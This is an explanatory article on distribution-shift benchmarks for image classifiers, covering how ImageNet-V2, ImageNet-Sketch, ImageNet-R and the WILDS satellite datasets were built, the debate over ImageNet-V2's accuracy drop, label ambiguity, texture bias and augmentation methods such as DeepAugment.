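# Testing vision models under distribution shift: the ImageNet variants and the WILDS satellite benchmarks

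## Background: training data, test data and fine-tuning

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Developers train it on labelled pictures and then score it on other pictures from the same source, so the score measures how well it handles pictures similar to those it was trained on. Once the classifier is in use, the pictures it receives are often different. Researchers call a difference between training data and test data a distribution shift, and a family of benchmarks now measures how much accuracy classifiers lose because of it.

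Suppose a laboratory trains a classifier on colour photographs, with goldfish as one of the classes, and then tests it on a black-and-white sketch of a goldfish. The correct label is still "goldfish", but the sketch has no orange and no tank, so a classifier that relied on either will probably fail. Suppose the laboratory then trains the same classifier further on satellite images from before 2013, so that it can tell a shopping mall from a school. An image from 2017 poses a similar problem, because the categories are the same but the image may show newer buildings and come from a newer satellite.

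### ImageNet and its scores

Most of this work starts from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng et al., 2014) describes the version that became the standard test, now usually called ImageNet-1K. It has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images, which the organisers gathered from Flickr and other search engines. Paid online workers then voted on whether each image showed its class. Many of the classes are similar (120 are dog breeds), but the labels are accurate. The organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors.

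The organisers also set aside 50,000 validation images, 50 for each class, and 100,000 test images whose labels they kept secret. Anyone who wanted a score on the test images had to submit predictions to a server, and most researchers used the validation images instead. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) used them for most of its experiments, and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) uses "validation set" and "test set" interchangeably for ImageNet. An "ImageNet accuracy" in the literature is therefore usually a score on the 50,000 validation images.

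The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the classifier's first choice is the correct label. Top-5 accuracy, which the original competition used, counts an image as correct if the right label is among the classifier's first five choices. Differences between scores are in percentage points, so a fall from 80% to 60% is 20 points, even though the classifier has lost a quarter of its correct answers.

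Any test set is a sample, so some of the difference between two scores is due to chance. For an accuracy p on n images, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It is widest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.98 percentage points for 10,000 images. Using an exact method, Recht and colleagues give a margin of at most one point either way for a test of that size, and at most two points at 99.99% confidence. A ten-point drop from one large test set to another is therefore too large to be due to sampling chance. The margin does not cover systematic differences in how people collected the two sets, which are the subject of the shift benchmarks.

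### In-distribution and out-of-distribution data

Test data are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different one. The satellite benchmark in the example above is part of *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts. The benchmark has an ID test set of 11,327 images from the same years as the training images and an OOD test set of 22,108 images from 2016 onwards. Neither test set shares a location with the training set, so a classifier cannot score well on either by memorising places.

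"Same source" is a matter of degree. ImageNet's organisers took the training images from the existing ImageNet collection, then gathered more by the same procedure and split those at random into validation and test sets, so even the validation images are not a random sample of the training pool. Whether an image is OOD also depends on what the model was trained on. A sketch is OOD for a classifier trained only on ImageNet, whose annotators were told to accept photographs but not drawings, but it may not be for one trained on pictures from all over the web.

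### Kinds of shift

Wang, Ge and colleagues point out in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) that the general problem of distribution shift is impossible to solve without some assumption about how the training and test data relate. Several standard terms are names for such assumptions.

In covariate shift, the distribution of images p(x) changes while p(y | x), the probability that an image x has the label y, stays the same. The goldfish sketch is an example. The training set has no sketches and the test set has only sketches, but the rule for which pictures show goldfish is unchanged. This helps less in practice than in theory, because a classifier that has never trained on anything like a sketch has had little chance to learn how the rule applies to sketches.

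In label shift, the mix of labels p(y) changes while p(x | y), the look of each class, stays the same. Koh and colleagues found that the African satellite images in their dataset contain far fewer recreational facilities and many more single-unit homes than images from elsewhere. A classifier trained mostly on other continents will have learned that such homes are rare, so it will tend to predict another class when an image is unclear. Koh and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the classifier's poor accuracy in Africa. The buildings themselves may also look different there, which would break the assumption that each class looks the same. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use "label shift" differently in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, where it refers to test images that arrive in an order correlated over time.

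Domain generalisation and subpopulation shift concern groups of data that Koh and colleagues call domains, such as the images from one year, country or hospital. If P(d) is the distribution of images within domain d and q(d) is that domain's share of the training data, the training data follow the mixture Σ q(d) P(d). The test data follow a mixture with different shares.

In domain generalisation, the training data includes no examples from the test domains. In Koh and colleagues' poverty-mapping dataset, for instance, a model trains on satellite images from 13 or 14 African countries and then estimates household wealth in four or five others. Ground surveys of wealth are expensive, and most African countries go at least four years between them. The dataset tests models on new countries because satellite estimates would be most useful where there are no surveys.

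In subpopulation shift, every test domain also appears in training, but in a different proportion. The usual worry is that a model does badly on a group that was rare in training and that the average score hides this. For example, a classifier might be right on 30% of satellite images from Africa and 60% of those from the rest of the world. If a tenth of the test images come from Africa, the average accuracy is 57%, only three points below the accuracy elsewhere. Researchers therefore usually report the accuracy on the worst group, which is 30% in this example.

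Real datasets mix these cases. The satellite land-use data involves domain generalisation across years, because the test years come after the training years, and subpopulation shift across regions, because all five regions appear in both the training and test sets. The African images are also an example of label shift.

### Natural and synthetic shifts

Researchers can obtain OOD images by finding new ones or by altering ones they already have. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift natural if the dataset relies only on unmodified images, and synthetic if someone has modified existing images to test robustness. Typical modifications are random noise, blur, simulated fog and heavy JPEG compression. Synthetic shifts are convenient because the experimenter knows exactly what changed, can make the change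 stronger or weaker, and can apply it to any picture. With a natural shift, lighting, composition and the type of object may all change together, and nobody can list every difference.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts often carried over little or not at all to natural ones, so the more convenient synthetic tests are not enough. They also argued that a fair comparison has to account for each model's ordinary ImageNet accuracy, and they used the term "effective robustness" for the part of a model's accuracy under shift that its ordinary accuracy does not predict.

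Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the finding on transfer. They collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr and found that results on artificial blur tracked results on these photographs. They also trained ResNet-50, a widely used network, on artificially distorted pictures, which cut its error rate on artistic renditions of objects from 63.9% to 53.2%. But when they trained models on North American shopfronts and tested them on French ones, error rates roughly doubled, and none of the distortion methods helped much.

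These results conflict less than the dispute suggests. Artificial distortion seems to help when the real change also affects texture or sharpness, and to do little when the objects themselves are different. Satellite images from another country seem to fall into the second case, as the French shopfronts do. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset consistently reduced it on satellite images.

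In current research, a technique that helps with one kind of shift may still help much less with the other. Huang and colleagues tested more than 20 techniques for adjusting CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, while it is in use. Without adjustment, CLIP scored 66.7% on ImageNet, an average of 57.2% on four natural variants of ImageNet, and 25.5% on artificially corrupted images. The best technique on the natural variants added 5.8 points there and 1.9 on the corrupted images. The best technique on the corrupted images added 5.4 points there but only 0.3 on the natural variants.

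### Pretraining, fine-tuning and zero-shot classification

A neural network classifier has many layers that turn a picture into a list of numbers, called its features, and a final layer that turns the features into a score for each class. Few classifiers are now trained from scratch. In pretraining, a developer trains the network on a large general dataset. In fine-tuning, the developer replaces the final layer with one for the new task and continues training, updating all or most of the network's weights. For their satellite land-use baseline, Koh and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet's photographs and fine-tuned it on the satellite images.

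Linear probing is an alternative to fine-tuning that takes less computation. The developer freezes the pretrained layers and trains only the new final layer. With 1,000 features and 62 classes, that layer has about 62,000 weights, in a network that may have many millions. Linear probing leaves the features that pretraining produced unchanged, while fine-tuning can improve or degrade them.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and both output lists of numbers of the same length. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs. Training moves the lists for an image and its own text closer together, and moves the lists for the batch's wrong pairings, about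 a billion of them, further apart.

To classify a picture, a user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and runs it through the text network. For each class y, the user then computes the similarity s(y), which is the cosine of the angle between the image's list of numbers and the description's list. The probability of class y is exp(s(y)/γ) / Σ exp(s(k)/γ), where the sum runs over all classes k and γ is a constant that CLIP learned in training. The prediction is the class with the highest probability. This is called zero-shot classification because the user supplies no labelled images for the task. Radford and colleagues report that CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training examples.

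### The six benchmarks

Four of the six benchmarks are variants of ImageNet. Recht and colleagues made ImageNet-V2 by repeating the process used to collect the original test set, and Wang and colleagues collected ImageNet-Sketch. ImageNet-R (ImageNet-Rendition) comes from *The Many Faces of Robustness*. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A (ImageNet-Adversarial) in *Natural Adversarial Examples* by selecting pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong. The other two benchmarks, FMoW-WILDS and PovertyMap-WILDS, are satellite datasets for land use and wealth, respectively. All six count as natural shifts, with the small exception that Wang and colleagues flipped and rotated some sketches to fill out classes that had too few.

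The ImageNet variants contain only test images. They are easy to use because anyone can run an existing classifier on them, whatever its training data, but two models with different scores may have trained on very different images. The WILDS datasets also include labelled training images, so researchers can compare training methods using the same training data, though they may still start from different pretrained models.

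ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each use only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the right comparison is accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes. ResNet-50's accuracy is about 76% on the full ImageNet test and about 92% on ordinary photographs of ImageNet-R's 200 classes. Comparing its ImageNet-R accuracy with the full test would therefore hide about 16 percentage points of the drop.

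In PovertyMap-WILDS, the model predicts a number rather than a class, namely an index of the assets that households own. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and surveyed values, where 1 means a perfect linear match and 0 means no linear relationship. Koh and colleagues compute it separately for urban and rural places and take the lower of the two, because a model can do well overall largely by distinguishing urban places from rural ones.

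| Benchmark | Images | Classes or target | What changes | Main metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 1,000 classes | A new collection made by the original procedure | Top-1 accuracy |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 classes | Black-and-white sketches replace photographs | Top-1 accuracy |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 classes | Paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions | Top-1 accuracy |
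| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 classes | Only photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong | Top-1 accuracy |
| FMoW-WILDS | About 141,700, of which 76,863 for training | 62 types of building or land use | Later years; accuracy compared across five regions | Worst-region accuracy |
| PovertyMap-WILDS | 19,669, of which about 10,000 for training | Asset wealth index | Countries absent from training | Lower of the urban and rural correlations |

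## ImageNet-V2: a repeat of the original test set

For most of a decade, researchers compared image classifiers on the same 50,000 ImageNet validation images. A developer would typically train several versions of a model, score each one on those images and publish the best. When many researchers select models this way, the chosen models may suit those particular images even if none were trained on them, and their published accuracies would then be too high. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting.

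Recht and colleagues built ImageNet-V2 to test whether existing models had overfitted to the original ImageNet test set. They ran the models on 10,000 new images. A model should score about the same on both sets if it had learned to recognise the 1,000 classes, and lower on the new set if it merely suited the old images.

### Collecting the new images

The original validation images came almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so Recht and colleagues searched Flickr using each class's name and synonyms. They searched photographs from July 2012 to July 2013, the year after the original dataset's final release, and extended the search to July 2014 for classes with too few good pictures. ImageNet might already have used the best photographs from the original period, and the new set might have included near-copies of old images if they had searched those years again, though doing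 so would have avoided any change over time.

They also sorted the search results by upload date instead of by Flickr's "relevance" ranking. Flickr may have used models trained on ImageNet to compute relevance, in which case the top results would have been pictures that were easy for existing classifiers to label. The searches produced 208,145 candidates.

Many of these images did not show the right object, so Recht and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, as ImageNet's organisers had done. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images and the definition of one class, and ticked the images that contained that class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who ticked it is the image's selection frequency. Every grid also included a few of the original validation images, so the selection frequencies for old and new images came from the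 same workers.

Recht and colleagues matched selection frequencies separately for each class because classes differ a lot. Nearly everyone recognises an African elephant, but many workers took the class "nail", which means the metal fastener, to include fingernails. The team sorted each class's original images into five bins by selection frequency and drew ten new images in the same proportions. If 30% of a class's original images had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, for instance, three of its ten new images came from that bin. The new images had an average selection frequency of 0.73, close to the original images' 0.71.

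Finally, the researchers went through 33 rounds of checking every image by hand and replacing the bad ones. Some of this required judgement. At one point, about half of the "great white shark" images showed museum models or statues, which were rarer in the original set, so the researchers replaced some of them with photos of live sharks. The checking raised model accuracy by about four points, so it cannot have caused the models' poor results on the finished set.

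### The drop in accuracy and its possible causes

The best of the 67 models that Recht and colleagues tested fell from 82.9% accuracy on the original images to 72.2% on the new ones. ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 63.3%, and AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The paper reports an overall drop of 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, roughly the level of the best competition entry of 2013, a loss equivalent to about five years of progress.

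To sort out the possible causes, Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let S be the original test images and D the full distribution of pictures that the original procedure could have produced. Let S′ and D′ be the same things for the new test. If A stands for a model's accuracy, then

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)].

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, or how much reusing the test images has inflated the model's score. The second is the distribution gap, or how much harder the new kind of image is than the old kind. The third is the generalisation gap, which here comes only from random sampling and is about one percentage point at most.

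That leaves adaptivity and distribution. Nobody can measure A(D) directly, so the two can't be told apart for a single model, but they can be by comparing 67 models from different years. Later models come after more rounds of tuning on the validation images, so if adaptive overfitting were the cause, their lead over older models should shrink on new images. Instead, the lead grew slightly, with each point of accuracy gained on the old test corresponding to about 1.1 points on the new one. The four best models on the old images were also the four best on the new ones, and no model moved more than five places in the ranking.

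This rules out the most worrying kind of overfitting, in which recent progress is partly an illusion, but not a kind that affects all models equally. If reusing the test set had inflated every score by, say, three points, the ranking would be the same. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a proper test would need unused images from the original collection. They recommend that the makers of future benchmarks withhold a second test set for several years for this purpose.

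Another of their experiments makes a large constant effect less likely. They removed five sets of 50,000 images from ImageNet's training data and, for each set, trained a new ResNet-50 on all the other images, including the old validation images. If years of tuning had favoured the old validation images, the new networks should have done worse on the held-out sets. The networks' top-5 accuracy was about 92.6% on all five sets, compared with 92.5% for the ordinary ResNet-50 on the validation images and 84.7% on ImageNet-V2. The evidence is not conclusive, because developers also tune their models to do well on the training images.

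Recht and colleagues offer two explanations for why so much reuse of the test set did so little harm, and no strong reason to prefer either. Researchers may use the test set in a restricted way, mostly to see whether a new model beats the previous best, and theoretical work shows that such restricted use can keep overfitting small. Alternatively, the models may be too similar for choosing the best of them to cause much overfitting, since networks trained by the same methods on the same data tend to make the same mistakes.

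### Three versions of the test

Recht and colleagues concluded that the distribution gap was the main cause and probably came from small differences in how people had judged the images. To see how much such differences matter, they built two more test sets from the same candidate images. The set described so far is MatchedFrequency, which is what people usually mean by "ImageNet-V2". The changes below are in percentage points relative to the original validation images, averaged over the models.

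| Version | Rule for choosing ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy | Change in top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same mix of selection frequencies as the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |
| Threshold0.7 | Any images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| TopImages | The images with the highest selection frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

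All three sets consist of correctly labelled Flickr photographs that most workers accepted, but average accuracy differs by about 14 points between the easiest and the hardest. That difference is as large as the one between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and two small networks of similar accuracy. Readers therefore need to know which version a V2 score comes from to interpret it.

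In the table, models do slightly worse on the Threshold0.7 images than on the original images, even though the Threshold0.7 images have a higher average selection frequency (0.85 versus 0.71). If a higher selection frequency means an easier picture, models should do better on Threshold0.7.

### The objection from noisy matching

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that the measured selection frequencies of the new images were too high, so MatchedFrequency was harder than it looked.

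Ten workers give only a rough estimate of the share of all workers who would accept an image. If 60% would accept it, a group of ten will still give it a score of 0.8 or more about one time in six. Scores can also come out too low, but the errors do not cancel out, because the Flickr candidates include many mediocre pictures and fewer excellent ones. A large share of the candidates that score 0.8 will be mediocre pictures with overestimated scores. The original ImageNet images had already been through one round of selection, so an original image that scores 0.8 is more likely to have a true acceptance rate that high. Matching the two sets on their scores therefore pairs original images with slightly worse new ones.

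Engstrom and colleagues explain this with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and the coins in the other are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and, to "match" the first pile, picks out the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand. The matched coins can't be told apart from the trick coins using those ten flips, however closely they are studied, but ten more flips would show that the matched coins are fair.

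They also give a simple mathematical model. Suppose that true selection frequencies follow the distribution Beta(α, β) among the Flickr candidates and Beta(α + 1, β), which leans towards higher values, among the original images. If n workers judge each image, the true frequencies in the matched set follow

n/(n + α + β) × Beta(α + 1, β) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × Beta(α, β).

The first term is the distribution that the researchers wanted, and the second is the unfiltered candidate pool. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, the weights are 10/14 and 4/14, or 0.71 and 0.29. The matched set is then equivalent to one with 29% of its images taken unfiltered from the pool. The original images would have an average true frequency of 0.60 and the matched images about 0.57, although the average score from the ten workers would be 0.60 for both. With 40 workers, the unfiltered share falls to 9%. The values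 of α and β are illustrative, but the problem disappears completely only with an unlimited number of workers.

Engstrom and colleagues checked whether this had happened by having 40 new workers judge each image in ImageNet-V2 and in a sample of the original set. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the V2 images. In the first study, the V2 average had been two points higher than the original.

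Both averages are much higher than before, which Engstrom and colleagues attribute mainly to better workers. They paid more per grid and accepted only people with a good record on the site. In an earlier study they cite, 16.4% of workers without such a record said they had once had a fatal heart attack, against 0.4% of those with one. Workers could not tell old images from new, so the change of workers should affect both alike and does not explain why the order reversed. The bias also appears in the original data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with only five of the ten judgements per image, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise caused part of the drop.

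The last step was to estimate how accurate models would be on V2 if its true selection frequencies had the same distribution as those of the original images. If g(s) is a model's accuracy on V2 images with true frequency s, and p(s) is the distribution of true frequencies in the original set, the corrected accuracy is the integral ∫ g(s) p(s) ds. Using the 40 workers' scores for the true frequencies cuts the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. This estimate is still somewhat biased, because 40 workers also make errors. A standard statistical correction reduces the drop to 4.6 points, and a fuller model of the workers' errors reduces it to 3.6, give or take 1.5.

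On this estimate, about 8 of the 11.7 points come from a mismatch in selection frequency. The other 3.6 could come from another difference between the two sets of images, adaptive overfitting, or both. The true remainder may be smaller, because the correction does not account for some workers ticking more images than others regardless of what the images show. The original images have also passed two rounds of judging, years apart and perhaps by slightly different standards, while the V2 images have passed only one.

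After the correction, each point gained on the old test comes with a gain of 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new one. There is still no sign that later models gain less on new images, as they would if they were overfitting to the old test, but no longer any evidence that they gain more.

Both groups of researchers agree that models do worse on images that fewer people accept, but Engstrom and colleagues dispute that ImageNet-V2 was a like-for-like repeat of the original test. Their objection seems right, since it rests on new measurements and the original study's own data, though the exact figure of 3.6 depends on the statistical model. It does not settle whether the additional hard images are hard for everyone or only for machines.

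### How people do on the same images

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* with five human participants, all authors of the paper. The paper's authors also included all four creators of ImageNet-V2.

ImageNet is difficult for people, mainly because it has many dog breeds and nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind. The participants therefore trained on original validation images that were not in the test and wrote a 400-page guide to the classes. They then labelled 1,000 original images and 1,000 V2 images in random order. An answer from a person or a model counted as correct if it matched any valid label for the image.

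The models lost about 5 to 8 points on V2, while none of the five human participants lost more than 0.9 points and one did slightly better. ResNet-50 fell from 84.2% to 75.7%. The best model, trained on a billion Instagram images, fell from 95.5% to 89.6%. A participant with nearly the same accuracy on the original images fell from 95.7% to 94.8%.

Each set had 1,000 images, so these scores have margins of error of one to two points, and a small drop in human accuracy could have gone undetected. Three of the five participants had also helped decide which labels were valid, although they then avoided the images for six months. The other two had never seen the test images. Earlier work on the labels would raise human scores on both sets, so it could not easily hide a five-point drop from one set to the other.

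This fits with what Engstrom and colleagues found. A low selection frequency means that casual workers, paid a few cents for each grid, often passed over the image. Sometimes they did so because of a problem with the image, and sometimes by mistake, as with the fingernails. People who have studied the classes can still label most such images correctly, but models often cannot. So the large drop on ImageNet-V2 partly reflects a harder mix of images, but many of the models' errors on those images are real.

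### Problems with the labels

A model can name something that is plainly in the picture and still be marked wrong, because an image can have several correct labels. ImageNet's organisers found almost no mistakes when they checked labels by hand, but they checked only whether each label was correct. Shankar and colleagues describe a wedding photograph labelled "picket fence" with a gown, a suit and a bow tie, all ImageNet classes, in the foreground. A picture of an African elephant may also show a "tusker", which ImageNet defines as any animal with visible tusks. Shankar and colleagues found more than one correct label in 18.2% of the original validation images they checked, and giving credit for any correct label raised the typical model's score by 8.9 points.

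Other audits also found this problem, but their estimates of its size differ. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) looked at images with several objects and found that in nearly a third of them, the official label was not what annotators saw as the main object. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), an analysis of the mistakes that models still make on ImageNet, cites a study that found several valid labels in 40 to 60% of the images it sampled. For ImageNet-V2, *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that 23.9% of images have two valid labels and another 24.0% have more than two. These figures depend heavily on how readily annotators accepted additional labels, so the difference between 48% for V2 and 18.2% for the original images does not by itself show that V2 is more ambiguous.

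*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (December 2024) compared the two sets directly and found more images with several valid labels in V2. It attributes a substantial part of the accuracy drop to these images rather than to real failures of the models. The human study supports a weaker version of this claim. It gave models credit for any valid label and still found drops of 5 to 8 points, so ambiguous images explain some of the original 11 to 14 points but probably not most of them. This explanation also overlaps with noisy matching. Workers may well pass over a picture whose labelled object is in the background, so the same image could have both a low selection frequency and several valid labels. The two effects therefore should not be added together.

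ImageNet-V2 also cannot detect overfitting to the way ImageNet was labelled. *Are we done with ImageNet?* collected new labels for the original validation images with a more careful procedure, and found that recent models had improved much less on the new labels than on the official ones. Some of the apparent progress may therefore have come from learning patterns in ImageNet's labelling process, such as which of several objects in an image tends to supply the label. Recht and colleagues deliberately copied that process for ImageNet-V2, so a model that had learned these patterns would benefit on both tests and keep its place in the ranking.

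### Reading a V2 score

Suppose a new model scores 80% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNet-V2. Most of the 11-point drop probably comes from V2's harder mix of images rather than from overfitting to the original test set, and every comparable model has a similar drop. Bad labels don't explain the lower score either, because trained people do about as well on V2 as on the original images.

A lead of about a point on V2 does not mean much, because it could be due to sampling chance, and some disagreements with the official labels are not errors. A V2 score is most informative as a measure of effective robustness, when it is compared with the scores of other models that have the same ImageNet accuracy.

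## ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-Rendition: known objects in unfamiliar styles

ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R consist mostly of pictures that ImageNet's organisers tried to keep out, whereas ImageNet-V2 consists of new photographs that resemble the old ones. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the instructions to ImageNet's annotators were "photos only, no painting, no drawings". ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are therefore out of distribution for a classifier trained only on ImageNet.

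ImageNet's training set still contains some drawings. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to tell photographs from renditions, meaning drawings, paintings and other stylised pictures. The classifiers labelled 1.2% of the 1.28 million training images as renditions (about 15,000) at their normal setting and 0.4% (about 5,000) at a very cautious one. Renditions are more common in some classes, such as triceratops, which has no living animals to photograph. Hendrycks and colleagues note that this class already has many renditions.

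### Texture bias

A photograph contains many clues to its label besides the object's shape. For example, a classifier can often recognise a leopard from a small patch of its spotted coat. Texture bias is a network's tendency to rely on such local patterns where a person would rely on overall shape. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, credit Geirhos and colleagues (2019) with demonstrating it in convolutional networks, which build their features from small filters that slide across the image. Researchers usually count colour as part of texture.

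A line drawing of a leopard shows its outline but not its colour or most of its coat. A classifier should still recognise the leopard if it has learned the shape, but not if it depends on the coat. Hendrycks and colleagues cite experiments in which people recognised line drawings as quickly and accurately as photographs.

However, a low score on drawings does not prove texture bias. Drawings also often lack a background and realistic shading, and artists may change an object's shape by exaggerating its proportions. A cleaner experiment is to change only the texture of the training images and test whether the model then classifies drawings more accurately.

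Xu and colleagues did roughly this by passing training images through a small filter with random weights, drawing new weights each time. Areas that looked alike before the filter still look alike after it, so shapes larger than the filter are preserved, but colours and fine patterns come out random. Even a filter one pixel wide, which only recolours the picture at random, helped a network trained on 10,000 handwritten digits. Its average accuracy on four other collections of digits rose from 53.5% to 69.2% when about a tenth of its training images were recoloured. Xu and colleagues also report that their full method beat earlier ones on ImageNet-Sketch by a large margin, as one would expect if reliance on texture were part of the problem.

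### How Wang and colleagues built and used ImageNet-Sketch

Wang and colleagues searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the name of each ImageNet class, limited the results to black and white, and took 100 pictures per class. They then deleted irrelevant pictures and those of similar classes by hand. They wanted 50 sketches for each of the 1,000 classes, to match the ImageNet validation set. If a class had fewer than 50 left, they added flipped and rotated copies.

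They built the dataset to test a training method of their own, patch-wise adversarial regularisation (PAR), which discourages a network from relying on local patterns. An early layer of a convolutional network produces a short list of numbers for each small patch of the image. PAR adds a side classifier that predicts the label of the whole image from one patch's list alone. If L is the network's ordinary classification loss and P is the side classifier's average loss over all patches, the side classifier trains to minimise P while the main network trains to minimise

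L − λP,

where λ is a constant that sets the strength of the penalty. The main network therefore gains by making individual patches uninformative, as long as it can still work out the label by combining them.

AlexNet's accuracy was 56.5% on the original ImageNet test but only 12.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. Five more passes through ImageNet's training data with PAR raised its ImageNet-Sketch accuracy to 13.1%, and the best variant, which also used data augmentation (altered copies of the training images), reached 15.0%. An earlier method with a similar aim reached 12.9%, so PAR improved on it only slightly.

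The PAR model's one-point gain over AlexNet is small, but it is not due to luck in which sketches were tested. Both models classified 5,025 sketches correctly, AlexNet alone got another 1,098 right, and the PAR model alone got another 1,617 right. If the two models were equally good, the last two counts should differ by about 50, but they differ by 519.

Wang and colleagues also looked at individual mistakes. AlexNet labelled a stethoscope as a hook, a tricycle as a safety pin and an Afghan hound as a mop. The PAR model got all three right, but it labelled three keyboards, two of them with missing keys, as crossword puzzles. Wang and colleagues chose these examples because they were interesting, so the examples don't show how common such errors are, but they suggest that texture is only part of the problem. The hook and the safety pin are small shapes, and a network that judges a picture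 by its parts can misclassify a sketch that has no texture.

### How Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-R

ImageNet-R covers many styles instead of one, including paintings, graffiti, embroidery, origami, sculptures, tattoos, toys, plush and plastic objects, and video game graphics. Hendrycks and colleagues collected most of its 30,000 images from Flickr by searching for class names combined with style words, such as "lighthouse cartoon". Mechanical Turk workers selected the images that showed a rendition of the class, using a modified version of the ImageNet-V2 interface. Graduate students then checked that every remaining image was labeled correctly and that no other label applied.

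The dataset has only 200 classes, partly because renditions of some objects, such as radiators, are scarce. Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted to limit label noise and to make sure that any wrong answer would be a bad mistake. With all 1,000 classes, annotators would have had to tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier. Some of this difficulty remains, because the smaller list still has about 30 dog breeds, including both toy and standard poodles.

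ImageNet-R also reuses the drawings from ImageNet-Sketch for its classes. With 50 drawings per class, they could make up as much as a third of ImageNet-R. Improvements on the two benchmarks are therefore partly measured on the same pictures.

### First results and the DeepAugment experiment

Hendrycks and colleagues compared each model's error rate on ImageNet-R with its error rate on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. All figures in the table are percentages except the gap, which is in percentage points.

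| Model | Error on photographs | Error on ImageNet-R | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 | 56.0 |
| with pretraining on about ten times more labelled images | 7.0 | 62.8 | 55.8 |
| with random speckle noise in training | 8.1 | 62.1 | 54.0 |
| with adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 | 43.5 |
| with Style Transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 49.6 |
| with AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 51.8 |
| with DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 50.3 |
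| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 45.2 |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 6.8 | 58.7 | 51.9 |

The extra labelled images in the second row came from the full ImageNet collection and made very little difference. Pretraining on a billion Instagram images cut the error of another large network from 57.5% to 24.2%, but Instagram has plenty of artwork, so ImageNet-R may not have been a distribution shift for that model.

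The methods that helped ResNet-50 most all vary the texture of training photographs. Style Transfer repaints the photographs in the styles of artworks, which also makes them slightly more like the test images. AugMix applies random mixtures of simple edits, such as shifting the picture or reducing the number of colours.

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced DeepAugment, which distorts training photographs by passing them through an image-to-image network and randomly altering the network as it processes them. For example, it may set some of the network's weights to zero or reverse their sign. The photographs come out with odd colours and textures, but the objects in them remain recognisable. Hendrycks and colleagues used two networks, one designed to sharpen low-resolution images and one to compress images, and then trained ResNet-50 on the clean photographs and both distorted versions.

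In a follow-up experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the two networks with untrained ones with random structures and weights, and the error on ImageNet-R was about the same, at 57.6%. The benefit therefore seems to come from the variety of the distortions rather than from anything the original networks had learned about images. Researchers disagree about how far such gains extend to other natural shifts. Even on ImageNet-R, the best ResNet-50 got more than half of the images wrong.

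### How a gap can shrink while a model gets worse

Adversarial training has the smallest gap in the table and the highest error in both columns. This method trains the network on images with tiny pixel changes chosen to cause as many mistakes as possible. It raised ResNet-50's error on photographs by 17.2 points and its error on renditions by 4.7 points. The gap between the two errors therefore fell by 12.5 points, even though the model recognised fewer renditions than before.

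At the extreme, a classifier that guesses at random among the 200 classes would be wrong 99.5% of the time on both photographs and renditions, so its gap would be zero. Using a ratio instead of a difference does not fix the problem. ResNet-50's accuracy on renditions is 39% of its accuracy on photographs, and adversarial training raises the ratio to 42%.

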